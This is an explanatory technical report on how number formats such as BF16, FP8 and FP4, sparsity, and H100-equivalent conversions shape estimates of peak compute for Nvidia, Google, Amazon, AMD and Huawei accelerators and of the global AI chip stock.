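# Numerical precision and the counting of AI compute: what FP8, FP4 and H100-equivalents do to estimates of the accelerator stock

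## How AI compute is counted, and why the number format matters

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, are processors specialised for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. To work out how much AI the world can build, researchers often start by estimating how many of these chips exist and how much arithmetic they could do together. The total depends on how many bits (zeros and ones) the chips use for each number. Compared with 16-bit numbers, Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast and 4-bit numbers four or six times as fast, depending on the version, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), an Nvidia technical report. The same stock of Blackwell chips can therefore have several correct totals, with the largest up to six times the smallest.

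### Operations, and operations per second

Most of an accelerator's work is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and a neural network processes data by multiplying it with large grids of learned numbers, called weights. The basic step is to multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total, as Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX and used to work on Google's TPUs, explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a lecture on chip design. Multiplying a two-by-two matrix by a list of two numbers takes four such steps.

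A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes a trillion steps, each consisting of one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2 × 10^12 FLOP. FLOP measure the amount of work, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures speed. A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s would need at least two milliseconds to multiply these matrices. According to Nvidia's report, training a frontier model takes tens to hundreds of yottaFLOP, and a hundred yottaFLOP is 10^26 FLOP. A hundred thousand of these chips, running constantly at peak speed, would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to do that much work.

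Using fewer bits makes chips faster because the circuits are smaller. Pope explained to Patel that a circuit multiplying a number of p bits by one of q bits needs p × q simple gates to form the partial products and about as many adders to sum them. Halving both widths therefore cuts the multiplier to a quarter of its size. Floating-point numbers complicate this because part of each number is an exponent, and halving the width only halves the data that has to move around the chip. For a long time, chip makers doubled the speed each time they halved the number of bits. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group that collects data on AI hardware, gives the same rule of thumb. It adds that common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to shrink further. Some of the past growth in FLOP/s per chip therefore came from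 a source that has nearly run out.

A format's name usually describes only the numbers being multiplied. Rounding errors accumulate in a long sum, so chips keep the running total in more bits. Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit inputs and output the finished sum in 32 bits.

### What an installed-stock estimate adds up

An installed-stock estimate covers all the AI accelerators sold or delivered up to some date. Chip makers rarely publish unit sales, so estimators have to infer them. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how Epoch AI does this. For AMD, Epoch starts from the company's statement that its Instinct accelerators brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. At $10,000 to $15,000 each, Epoch's price range for AMD's main chip that year, $5 billion would buy about 330,000 to 500,000 chips. Epoch's actual model also includes cheaper and more expensive products.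 For Amazon, Epoch starts from two data-centre campuses with about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, guesses that these hold roughly half of the total, and arrives at 2 to 3 million.

Epoch AI counts chips delivered. It tries to include chips that are ready to install but not yet switched on, and it does not subtract chips that owners have retired. Including retired chips probably matters little, because the stock grows so fast that most of it shipped in the last two years. By this count, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by the end of 2025.

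Adding up 20 million chips of different types requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (2026) put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's value in H100e is its peak 8-bit speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. An alternative measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format used. In most of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for chip sales, the top is about twice the bottom. Counting the same chips in 8-bit instead of 16-bit FLOP/s raises the total by about the same factor.

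Chip makers also quote two kinds of peak performance figure. A dense figure counts every operation the chip performs, while a sparse figure also counts operations it skips because some inputs have been set to zero. Epoch AI uses dense figures for its stock estimates, as it did in *Trends in machine learning hardware*.

### How a few bits make a number

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, a few hold an exponent, which sets the rough size, and the rest hold a fraction, which fills in the detail. Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, an industry standard for small formats, give the rule for ordinary values:

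value = (−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M / 2^m)

S is the sign bit, E and M are the exponent and fraction fields read as whole numbers, and m is the number of fraction bits. The bias lets the exponent go negative. *A Power-Efficient Hardware Implementation of L-Mul* (2024) defines it as 2^(e−1) − 1 for an exponent field of e bits, which is 127 for eight bits, 15 for five, 7 for four and 1 for two.

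In an 8-bit format with four exponent bits and three fraction bits, the pattern 0 1000 011 has a positive sign, E = 8 and M = 3, so its value is 2^(8−7) × (1 + 3/8) = 2.75. The next pattern up, 0 1000 100, represents 3, and the format has no values between the two. A chip using this format has to store 2.7 as 2.75.

The small formats are named after their layout. E4M3, for example, has four exponent bits and three fraction bits (M stands for mantissa, another word for the fraction). The table shows how the rule applies to the six formats that matter for AI chips, and what 2.7 rounds to in each.

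| Format | Sign, exponent, fraction bits | Largest value | Smallest value at full precision | Gap just above 1 | 2.7 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^−38 | 0.00000012 | 2.70000005 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 0.000061 | 0.00098 | 2.6992 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^−38 | 0.0078 | 2.7031 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 0.0156 | 0.125 | 2.75 |
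| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 0.000061 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |

The gap between neighboring representable numbers doubles at each power of two, so the rounding error stays roughly constant as a share of the number. At worst, rounding shifts a value by 0.4% in BF16, about 6% in E4M3 and 20% in FP4.

Exponent bits determine a format's range, and fraction bits determine its precision. BF16 is FP32 with most of the fraction cut off, and E5M2 is FP16 shortened in the same way. Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022) defined E4M3 and E5M2, two versions of FP8, in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, a proposal by Nvidia, Arm and Intel. They recommend E4M3 for a model's weights and activations (the intermediate results) and E5M2 for gradients (the corrections computed during training). They also extended the range of E4M3. The usual convention reserves the highest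 exponent for infinity and for "not a number", an error code. They dropped infinity and kept a single error pattern for each sign, which raised the largest value from 240 to 448.

FP4 has few enough values to list in full. With a bias of 1, the exponent field 01 gives 1 and 1.5, 10 gives 2 and 3, and 11 gives 4 and 6. When the exponent field is zero, the leading 1 in the formula drops out, which adds 0 and 0.5. The complete list is 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6, and both inputs to a 4-bit multiplication must come from it.

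### Why small formats need a shared scale factor

The numbers inside a neural network do not naturally match the values FP4 can represent, which lie between −6 and 6. For example, if four neighbouring weights are 0.02, −0.09, 0.11 and 0.24, rounding each to the nearest FP4 value turns them all into 0 and loses the information they held.

The solution is to store one extra number, a scale factor, for the group. The largest weight is 0.24 and the largest FP4 value is 6, so the scale factor is 0.24 / 6 = 0.04. Dividing the weights by 0.04 gives 0.5, −2.25, 2.75 and 6, which round to the FP4 values 0.5, −2, 3 and 6. Multiplying these by 0.04 gives 0.02, −0.08, 0.12 and 0.24. Two of the four match the original weights exactly, and the other two are off by about 10%.

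One large weight can make the rest of its group less accurate. If the last weight were 2.4, the scale factor would have to be 0.4, and the group would be rounded to 0, 0, 0.2 and 2.4. This is why 4-bit formats such as MXFP4 and Nvidia's NVFP4 give each small block of numbers its own scale.

FP8 has far more range, so a single scale factor for a whole tensor (a matrix or a larger array of numbers) is often enough, but it still needs some scaling. Micikevicius and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model in BF16, then converted it to E4M3 without scale factors, using only the same fixed exponent shift for every tensor. When they converted just the inputs to the matrix multiplications, the model matched the original with several different shifts. When they also converted the connections that carry data around each layer, no single shift worked. Perplexity, a measure of prediction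 error, was 12.59 with the standard exponent setting, compared with 10.19 for the BF16 original.

Values can also exceed the top of the range, and software handles this in different ways. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of test cases for number formats, records that 1,000 converted to E4M3 becomes 448 under one convention and an error code under another. The industry standard permits both conventions.

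Scale factors add little storage or arithmetic. In the MX standard, 32 four-bit numbers share one 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.25 bits per number. When a chip multiplies two such blocks and sums the products, it can apply both scales once, to the total, so nearly all of the arithmetic stays in the fast format.

### From peak speed to training work

A peak figure is the most a chip can do on paper. What forecasters usually care about is how much training a stock can support, and four quantities decide that:

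usable training compute per second = number of chips × peak throughput in the format used × utilisation in that format × worth of one operation relative to a 16-bit one

Utilisation is the share of the peak that a training run achieves. It tends to fall as the format gets faster, because some steps stay in 16 or 32 bits or wait for data from memory, and these do not speed up along with the multiplications. The last term allows for lost accuracy. If a low-precision run needs 5% more operations to reach the same quality as a 16-bit run, each of its operations counts as about 0.95 (1/1.05) of a 16-bit operation. For 16-bit training the term is 1 by definition.

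In an invented example, a million chips each have a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. Utilisation is 40% in 16-bit and 30% in 8-bit, and an 8-bit operation counts as 0.95 of a 16-bit one. The stock then delivers 4.0 × 10^20 usable FLOP/s in 16-bit and 5.7 × 10^20 in 8-bit, so doubling the peak raises usable compute by a little over 40%. Someone who mistook the 8-bit peak for a 16-bit one and applied the usual 40% utilisation would get 8 × 10^20. That overstates usable compute by a factor of 1.4 if developers train in 8-bit, and by a factor of two if they train in 16-bit. Counting only the 16-bit peak when developers train in 8-bit would miss 30% of the usable compute.

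The formula describes a stock used entirely for training. Only part of any real stock is used this way, because the same chips also serve users and, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, much of the world's capacity is outside the top laboratories.

Unlike a count in raw FLOP/s, a count in H100-equivalents (H100e) does not double when the number format drops from 16 to 8 bits, provided the chip doubles its speed as the H100 does. Many forecasts use H100e, while others give totals in FLOP, often assuming 16-bit arithmetic. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025), part of a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that the world's stock would grow from 10 million H100e to 100 million by the end of 2027. Since these forecasts were made, both chips and training methods have moved towards 8 and 4 bits. Does a stock counted in low-precision FLOP, or in H100e,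 therefore overstate how much training the chips can do compared with forecasts made at higher precision, and if so, by how much?

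## What the peak figures for Blackwell and Rubin chips are made of

A chip's peak throughput comes from a short multiplication. Nvidia's accelerators, which it calls GPUs, contain many copies of one block, the streaming multiprocessor (SM). The matrix-multiplication circuits in each SM, known as tensor cores, complete a fixed number of multiply-and-add steps in every clock cycle. Each step counts as two operations:

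peak FLOP/s = number of SMs × steps per SM per cycle × 2 × cycles per second

*Vera Rubin*, an analysis by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the inputs to the peak figures for Nvidia's last two generations. The Blackwell GPU in Nvidia's GB200 systems has 160 SMs running at 1.90 GHz, and each SM completes 16,384 steps per cycle in 4-bit arithmetic. With each step counted as two operations, the peak is 9.96 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which Nvidia rounds to 10 petaFLOP/s (one petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s). Rubin, the next generation, has 224 SMs running at 2.38 GHz, and each completes 32,768 steps per cycle. The same calculation gives 34.9 petaFLOP/s, which Nvidia lists as 35.

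The number format mainly affects the steps per cycle. In BF16, a GB200 chip completes about 4,096 steps per SM per cycle, a quarter of its FP4 rate. The SM count and clock speed are the same in both formats.

### Why fewer bits give more operations per second

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit adds their exponents and multiplies their fractions, so the quadratic saving that Pope described applies only to the fraction bits. WikiChip, an online encyclopedia of chip design, estimates a multiplier's size by squaring the number of fraction bits, including the leading 1 that the format doesn't store. This gives 24² = 576 units for FP32, 11² = 121 for FP16 and 8² = 64 for BF16. The same rule gives 16 for the E4M3 version of FP8 and 4 for FP4. Real circuits come close to these ratios. In *BFloat16*, Wang and Kanwar (2019) of Google put a BF16 multiplier at about half the size of an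 FP16 one and an eighth the size of an FP32 one.

By this rule, a designer who replaced BF16 multipliers with FP4 ones could fit sixteen times as many into the same space, but GB200 gets only a fourfold speed-up. This is partly because chips keep their running totals in higher precision, so the adders shrink much less than the multipliers. On an older 45-nanometre process, an FP16 multiplier took 1,640 square micrometres and an FP32 adder took 4,184, according to *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a conference keynote by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023). Tensor cores can reduce the adder area per product by adding several products at once, but they cannot eliminate it.

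The other limit is the wires and memory that supply the multipliers, which can deliver only twice as many numbers when each number is half as wide. In *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, another SemiAnalysis study, Patel and Nishball (2024) multiplied each chip's FLOP/s by the bits per number and divided by its memory bandwidth. The ratio was about the same in most formats. For GB200, 2.5 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits, 5 at 8 bits and 10 at 4 bits all give a product of 40. So the usual doubling of speed follows the limit on moving data more closely than the limit on multiplying.

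Moving data also uses a lot of energy. In Dally's figures, reading 32 bits from main memory takes 640 picojoules, while multiplying two FP32 numbers takes 3.7. Chips therefore reuse each number many times after fetching it, and shorter numbers let them keep more data close to the multipliers.

Storing numbers in fewer bits raises a chip's peak only if the chip has circuits that multiply in the shorter format. An H100 can hold weights in FP4, but it converts them to FP8 before multiplying, so Patel and Nishball credit it with the same speed in FP4 and FP8. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that Rubin has a similar mode, in which each weight is a 3-bit index into a table of eight FP8 values and the multiplication runs at FP8. This mode serves models faster when reading weights from memory is the bottleneck, but it does not raise the chip's peak FLOP/s.

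### How much of Nvidia's past gain came from number formats

Dally's keynote also broke down the growth in single-chip performance over roughly a decade. The chart runs from the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, to the H100, at 4,000 trillion. Dally split this thousandfold gain into four factors:

16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (manufacturing process) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

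Number formats are the largest factor in the thousandfold gain from the K20X to the H100. Because the factors multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where formats account for 40% of the gain, complex instructions for 37%, the manufacturing process for 13% and sparsity for 10%. The K20X figure is for FP32, and the H100 figure is for sparse 8-bit arithmetic. Without the factors for formats and sparsity, the gain is about 31-fold.

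The "complex instructions" are single commands that multiply whole blocks of a matrix. By Dally's figures, fetching and decoding a command and fetching its inputs takes about 30 picojoules. One FP16 multiply-and-add takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is twenty times the energy used for the arithmetic. For a command that multiplies blocks of 8-bit integers, the overhead is only 16%.

Dally's factor of 16 for formats is larger than a specification sheet would suggest. Going from 32 bits to 8 halves the width twice, which would normally give a fourfold speed-up. According to StatNano (2023), which reprints a report on the keynote, Dally explained that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. The 16, which is four squared, therefore seems to include the full saving in the multiplier. The gain from formats is also hard to separate from the gain from instructions,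 because the block-multiplying instructions in Dally's list work on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers and the two improvements arrived together. The 40% share is best read as an informed judgment by someone who helped design the chips.

Dally has since extended the series in a talk summarised in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), which puts the gain at 5,000-fold over 12 years. The formats now run from FP32 to Nvidia's 4-bit NVFP4, and multi-die packaging is a new contributor. Five thousand times the K20X's 3.94 teraFLOP/s is about 20 petaFLOP/s, which matches GB200's peak in sparse FP4.

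### Dense peaks from the A100 to Rubin

The table gives dense peaks per GPU package in petaFLOP/s, or in 10^15 integer operations per second for INT8, an 8-bit integer format. A package can contain more than one die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits.

| Chip | Compute dies | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1 | 0.312 | none | none | 0.624 |
| H100 | 1 | 0.989 | 1.98 | none | 1.98 |
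| GB200 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| GB300 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 0.17 |
| Rubin | 2 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 0.25 |

Few of these numbers can be copied directly from Nvidia's pages. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and 3,958 in FP8 (a teraFLOP/s is a thousandth of a petaFLOP/s), but according to a footnote, both figures are halved without sparsity. The A100 figures are derived from Dally's chart, which gives 1,248 trillion INT8 operations per second with sparsity. Halving that number gives the dense INT8 rate, and halving it again gives the dense BF16 rate.

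Nvidia lists GB200 by the "superchip", a board with two GPUs, at 20 petaFLOP/s in FP8 and 10 in BF16. Both figures are sparse, so the dense figure for one GPU is a quarter of each. The FP4 row gives both sparse and dense figures, 40 and 20. For GB300, Nvidia gives totals for a rack of 72 GPUs, with both figures for FP4 but only the sparse one for FP8. Dividing the rack's 720 petaFLOP/s of FP8 by 72 therefore gives a sparse figure of 10 per GPU, and the dense figure is 5. On Nvidia's Rubin page, the FP8 and BF16 figures are already dense, so halving them would undercount the chip by a factor of two. That page no longer has an INT8 row, but Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* reproduces an earlier version of the table that does.

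The same silicon also runs at different speeds in different servers. Nvidia's HGX boards use the B200, a Blackwell GPU with a lower power limit than the GPUs in the GB200. Patel and Nishball list the B200 at 2.25 petaFLOP/s in dense BF16 and the B100 at 1.75. An estimate that uses the GB200's peak for every B200 overstates the B200's peak by 11%.

Nvidia has also changed what it counts as a GPU. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, reported that Nvidia would count each die as a GPU from Rubin onwards, so a rack with 72 packages would be called NVL144. At the end of that year, Nvidia went back to counting packages. A forecast written between these changes may include twice as many Rubin "GPUs" as a later one describing the same racks.

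### The twentyfold gap between GB200 and H100

Nvidia's highest figure for a GB200 chip is 20 petaFLOP/s, and the usual H100 figure in estimates of 16-bit training is 0.99. Dividing one by the other makes GB200 look about twenty times as fast. The ratio has three parts:

20 / 0.989 ≈ 2 (sparse instead of dense) × 4 (4 bits instead of 16) × 2.5 (same format, both dense)

The 2 refers to 2:4 sparsity, which requires the developer to set two weights in every group of four to zero. Few developers have done this, because it requires pruning and then retraining the model, and the rigid pattern reduces accuracy. Patel and colleagues describe it as something "which no one uses". AMD has stopped supporting it for the small MX formats on its MI355X accelerator to save space on the chip.

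The factor of 4 applies to work done in FP4 but not to work done in BF16. Much of the remaining factor of 2.5, the gain at matched precision, comes from a second die, which raises the silicon area from about 800 square millimetres in an H100 to about 1,600 in a Blackwell GPU. Patel and Nishball calculated that the air-cooled B200 delivers only 14% more FP16 FLOP/s per unit of area than the H100, and GB200 delivers 26% more. GB200 can run faster because it is liquid-cooled and can draw up to 1,200 watts, compared with the H100's 700. They put GB200's improvement over the H100 in FLOP/s per watt at 47%.

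Other headline comparisons also mix formats. Nvidia advertises Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in GB300 systems, as 7.5 times as fast as the H100, comparing 15 petaFLOP/s in FP4 with 2 petaFLOP/s in FP8. The 7.5 is the product of a 2.5-fold gain in FP8, a factor of 2 from halving the bits, and a factor of 1.5 from extra 4-bit capacity. For Rubin, Chu and colleagues note that a claimed fivefold gain over GB200 compares Rubin's inference figure of 50 petaFLOP/s with GB200's dense figure of 10. The dense gain is 3.5-fold in FP4 and FP8, and 1.6-fold in BF16.

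Since the H100, Nvidia's chips have become faster at 16-bit arithmetic by having more transistors. Nvidia gives 80 billion transistors for the H100, 208 billion for Blackwell and, in its description of the Nvidia Rubin architecture, 336 billion for Rubin. Dense BF16 throughput per billion transistors is 12.4 teraFLOP/s for the H100, 12.0 for GB200 and 11.9 for Rubin. In FP8 the figures are 24.7, 24.0 and 52.1, and Rubin's extra gain comes from giving a larger part of the chip's capacity to short formats.

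### Where half the bits no longer means twice the speed

The H100 and GB200 follow the old rule exactly. In GB300, FP4 is three times as fast as FP8 instead of twice, because Nvidia raised FP4 throughput by half and left FP8 and BF16 unchanged. According to Patel and colleagues, it made room by replacing many of the circuits for FP64, a 64-bit format for scientific computing, with 4-bit and 6-bit circuits. FP64 throughput fell from about 40 teraFLOP/s per GPU to 1.4.

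INT8 fell about as steeply, to a thirtieth of its GB200 level. A company that serves its models in INT8 would get a lower peak from a GB300 than from an A100, a chip two generations older. So the rule cannot fill gaps in a specification table either, because doubling GB300's BF16 figure gives the right figure for FP8 but one thirty times too high for INT8.

GB300 has a dense FP4 peak of 15 petaFLOP/s, up from 10 for GB200, but both have a sparse peak of 20. Sparsity therefore adds only a third to GB300's dense figure. An analyst who halves the sparse figure, which works for GB200, will put GB300's dense peak at 10 and miss the improvement.

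Rubin departs from the rule at a different point. FP4, at 35 petaFLOP/s, is twice as fast as FP8, but FP8 is 4.4 times as fast as BF16. Chu and colleagues trace this to the tensor cores. The new chip has 1.4 times as many SMs as GB200 and a clock 1.25 times as fast, and both of these help every format. Nvidia also doubled the width of the tensor cores, but only for FP4 and FP8:

1.4 × 1.25 × 2 = 3.5

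Without the last factor the product is 1.75, a little above the 1.6 that Nvidia's BF16 figure implies.

The doubling is along the K dimension of the matrix multiplication. Each entry in the result is the sum of K products, one for each position along a row of the first matrix and a column of the second. The tensor core processes these products in slices. Ibarra and colleagues report that Rubin's new FP4 instruction covers 128 positions, twice as many as Blackwell's, so a multiplication needs half as many passes. Blackwell Ultra has an instruction that covers 96, which matches its 1.5-fold gain in FP4.

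Chu and colleagues interpret the choice as a sign that Nvidia expects most training and inference to move from BF16 to FP8 and FP4. If that happens, the uneven speedup will matter little to customers, but it makes estimates of compute more sensitive to the choice of format than they were for earlier chips. GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in both BF16 and FP8, so its H100-equivalent value is nearly the same in either format. Rubin is 4 times as fast as an H100 in BF16 and 8.8 times as fast in FP8, so a count of Rubin chips in H100-equivalents is more than twice as high if the estimator uses FP8.

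### Rubin's 50 petaFLOP/s for inference and 35 for training

Nvidia lists Rubin's FP4 performance as 50 petaFLOP/s for inference (running a finished model) and 35 petaFLOP/s for training. Both figures use the same 4-bit format, but Nvidia's footnotes describe the inference figure as sparse and the training figure as dense.

Rubin's sparsity differs from the older kind in that it applies to activations instead of weights, and the chip creates it while the model is running. Nvidia's main example is attention, the part of a language model that decides how much each token (a word or piece of a word) should draw on the others. The steps are:

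1. The chip computes a relevance score for each pair of tokens, using ordinary dense arithmetic.
2. In every group of four scores it keeps two and records their positions.
3. The softmax step, which turns scores into weights, runs only on the scores that remain.
4. The final multiplication, which combines information from the tokens according to those weights, skips the missing ones.

The output is still dense, so the rest of the model does not need to change. Developers also avoid the pruning and retraining that were the main obstacle to using 2:4 sparsity before.

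Whether this reduces accuracy is less settled. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues understood the feature as skipping only values that were already zero, which could not change the result. They added that many engineers doubted it would work well and that the figure of 50 might be "purely marketing". By July, Nvidia's technical description had made clear that the chip can discard nonzero scores. Ibarra and colleagues pointed out that dropping half of the scores might harm accuracy, and that Nvidia had published no accuracy data. The first outside benchmarks of Rubin, by the cloud company CoreWeave, did not appear to use the feature. Nvidia presented accuracy results in August, and ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on the talk, describes benchmark results with sparsity as tracking the dense results across the benchmarks shown. These results are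 encouraging for inference, though they come from the company that sells the chip. They do not bear on training, for which Nvidia itself uses the dense figure.

The 50 petaFLOP/s figure is also an upper limit that depends on the workload, and it is only 1.43 times the dense peak. Halving it to remove sparsity would give 25 petaFLOP/s, well below the true dense figure. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues made the opposite mistake, reporting that Rubin would offer 50 petaFLOP/s of dense FP4. A forecast that relied on this would have overstated the chip's dense peak by 43%, regardless of whether developers train in FP4.

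Nvidia's specification for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs gives 2,000 exaFLOP/s (1 exaFLOP/s is 10^18 FLOP/s) for FP4 inference, 1,400 for FP4 training, 700 for FP8 and 160 for BF16. The highest figure is 12.5 times the lowest. For a data centre full of H100s, the highest figure (sparse FP8) would be four times the lowest (dense BF16).

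## Converting chips into H100-equivalents

The world's stock of AI chips includes more than twenty types, from Nvidia's A100 to its GB300, and no single number format suits all of them. Counting in H100-equivalents (H100e) mostly avoids this problem, because the choice between 16 and 8 bits cancels out for any chip that, like the H100, runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. This is true of nearly all the chips sold up to late 2025, but not of the Rubin chips that Nvidia began selling in 2026.

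### Three conversion methods

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimated shipments, divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit performance, in either floating-point (FP8) or integer (INT8) format, by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. It then multiplies this ratio by the number of chips shipped.

Google's TPU v7, for example, peaks at about 4,600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 2.3 times the H100's speed. Epoch AI estimated that about 80,000 had shipped by early November 2025, so they counted as 187,000 H100e.

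For chips with no 8-bit mode, the estimators use the 16-bit peak instead, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). You et al. describe the numerator as the highest rating in any format of at least 8 bits, which suggests that the divisor is still the H100's 8-bit peak. If so, a chip with only 16-bit circuits counts for half as many H100-equivalents as it would in a 16-bit comparison. This count is reasonable for 8-bit work, which the chip has to run at its 16-bit speed, but too low for 16-bit training.

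Two years earlier, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) converted each company's chips to H100e by their FP16 tensor-core performance. Epoch AI says it now uses 8-bit speeds because, as it understands, 8-bit formats have become widespread in inference and in training at the major labs. It measures in H100s because a familiar chip is easier to picture than a total in operations per second, and the H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

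US export rules rely on a different measure, total processing performance (TPP). The Commerce Department uses it to decide which chips need a licence:

TPP = dense peak in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

If a chip's formats give different products, its TPP is the highest one. The H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824 in BF16 and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 in FP8, which are the same apart from rounding. Dividing another chip's TPP by about 15,800 gives its value in H100e. Regulators can use TPP to set one threshold for chips that support different formats, but they have to assume that an operation's value is proportional to its bit length, so that two 4-bit operations equal one 8-bit operation. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warns that this can mislead when the chips come from different generations, because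 the formats are not interchangeable for many AI workloads.

### Why the number format usually cancels out

How far a chip's H100e value depends on the format follows from its own speed-up:

H100e at 8 bits ÷ H100e at 16 bits = (chip's 8-bit speed ÷ chip's 16-bit speed) ÷ 2

The 2 at the end is the H100's speed-up. GB200 runs at 2,500 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 5,000 in FP8, so its speed-up is also 2 and the right-hand side equals 1. Dividing GB200's speed by the H100's gives 2.53 in both BF16 (2,500 / 989) and FP8 (5,000 / 1,979). GB200's TPP is 40,000 whether calculated as 2,500 × 16, 5,000 × 8 or 10,000 × 4, which is also 2.53 times the H100's.

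Epoch AI makes this argument when it says the choice of metric does not matter in most cases. The argument also explains why the move from 16-bit to 8-bit speeds between 2024 and 2026 left the H100e figures almost unchanged.

Converting H100e into operations per second requires choosing a number format. A million H100e is 0.99 × 10^21 FLOP/s in BF16 and 1.98 × 10^21 in FP8. A forecaster who multiplies a stock in H100e by the H100's 8-bit peak and compares the result with training runs measured in 16-bit FLOP reintroduces the factor of two that the H100e ratio had removed.

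A chip's H100e value can also be the same at two precisions and still overstate what the chip can do in practice. An A100 is worth 0.32 H100e in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, but its 8-bit circuits handle only integers. In a training run that uses FP8 on H100s, the A100 would have to use BF16, at 312 trillion operations per second against the H100's 1,979, and would do the work of only 0.16 H100s. This hardly affects the world total, because A100s and the A800, the version Nvidia made for China, account for less than 2% of the H100e in the stock. It matters more when estimating what a particular older cluster could train.

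### Chips whose value depends on the format

The table gives each chip's value in H100e by each method. The last column divides the chip's FP4 peak by the H100's FP8 peak, since the H100 has no native FP4 arithmetic.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | TPP | FP4 against the H100's FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.28 | no FP4 |
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | no FP4 |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
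| GB300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 17.7 |

TPU v4 performs about 275 trillion operations per second at both 8 and 16 bits. The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a TPU v4 counts for half as many H100-equivalents (H100e) by 8-bit speed as by 16-bit speed. Google's TPU v4i and AMD's MI250X also gain no speed at 8 bits. These chips are old and few, but they can affect the estimate for a single company in an early year. In Epoch AI's data, which for Google begin in late 2022, the TPUs shipped by the end of 2023 come to 207,000 H100e by 8-bit speed and 245,000 by 16-bit speed, a difference of 19%.

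GB300's extra FP4 capacity raises its TPP value from 2.5 to 3.8, because TPP uses the format that gives the highest value. A customer who trains in FP8 does not benefit from the increase. The 7.6 in the last column is the right ratio only for a job that would run entirely in FP4 on a GB300 but would have to run in FP8 on an H100. For any other job, the ratio mixes formats and counts the GB300 as three times as fast as it is in FP8.

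With Rubin, the conversion values differ even at matched precision, because Nvidia sped up FP8 much more than BF16. Both values are correct, but "a million H100e of Rubin" could mean 113,000 chips if converted at FP8 or 248,000 if converted at BF16.

For Huawei's Ascend 910C, the cancellation is an assumption. You et al. found 16-bit ratings of 780 to 800 trillion operations per second but no published 8-bit rating, so they assumed that the chip is about twice as fast in INT8 as in FP16. If it were no faster in INT8, its 8-bit value would fall by half, and the stock of 650,000 chips would count as 250,000 H100e instead of 500,000. The difference is a little over 1% of the world total and about a third of Huawei's total.

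### Recounting the stock up to late 2025

Epoch AI's January 2026 table lists shipments by chip type and quarter, so anyone can repeat the count in a different number format. Most of the entries run to about the end of October 2025, and those for Amazon and Huawei run to the end of the year. The entries total 20.7 million chips. The table below converts them to H100e in three ways, with results in millions. The FP4 column uses FP4 values for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and 8-bit values for all others.

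| Chips | Number (millions) | All at 16 bits | All at 8 bits | Blackwell at FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2.54 | 6.41 | 6.41 | 15.19 |
| Older Nvidia | 6.93 | 4.97 | 4.97 | 4.97 |
| Google TPU | 5.66 | 3.14 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Amazon | 3.50 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| AMD | 0.79 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Huawei | 1.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
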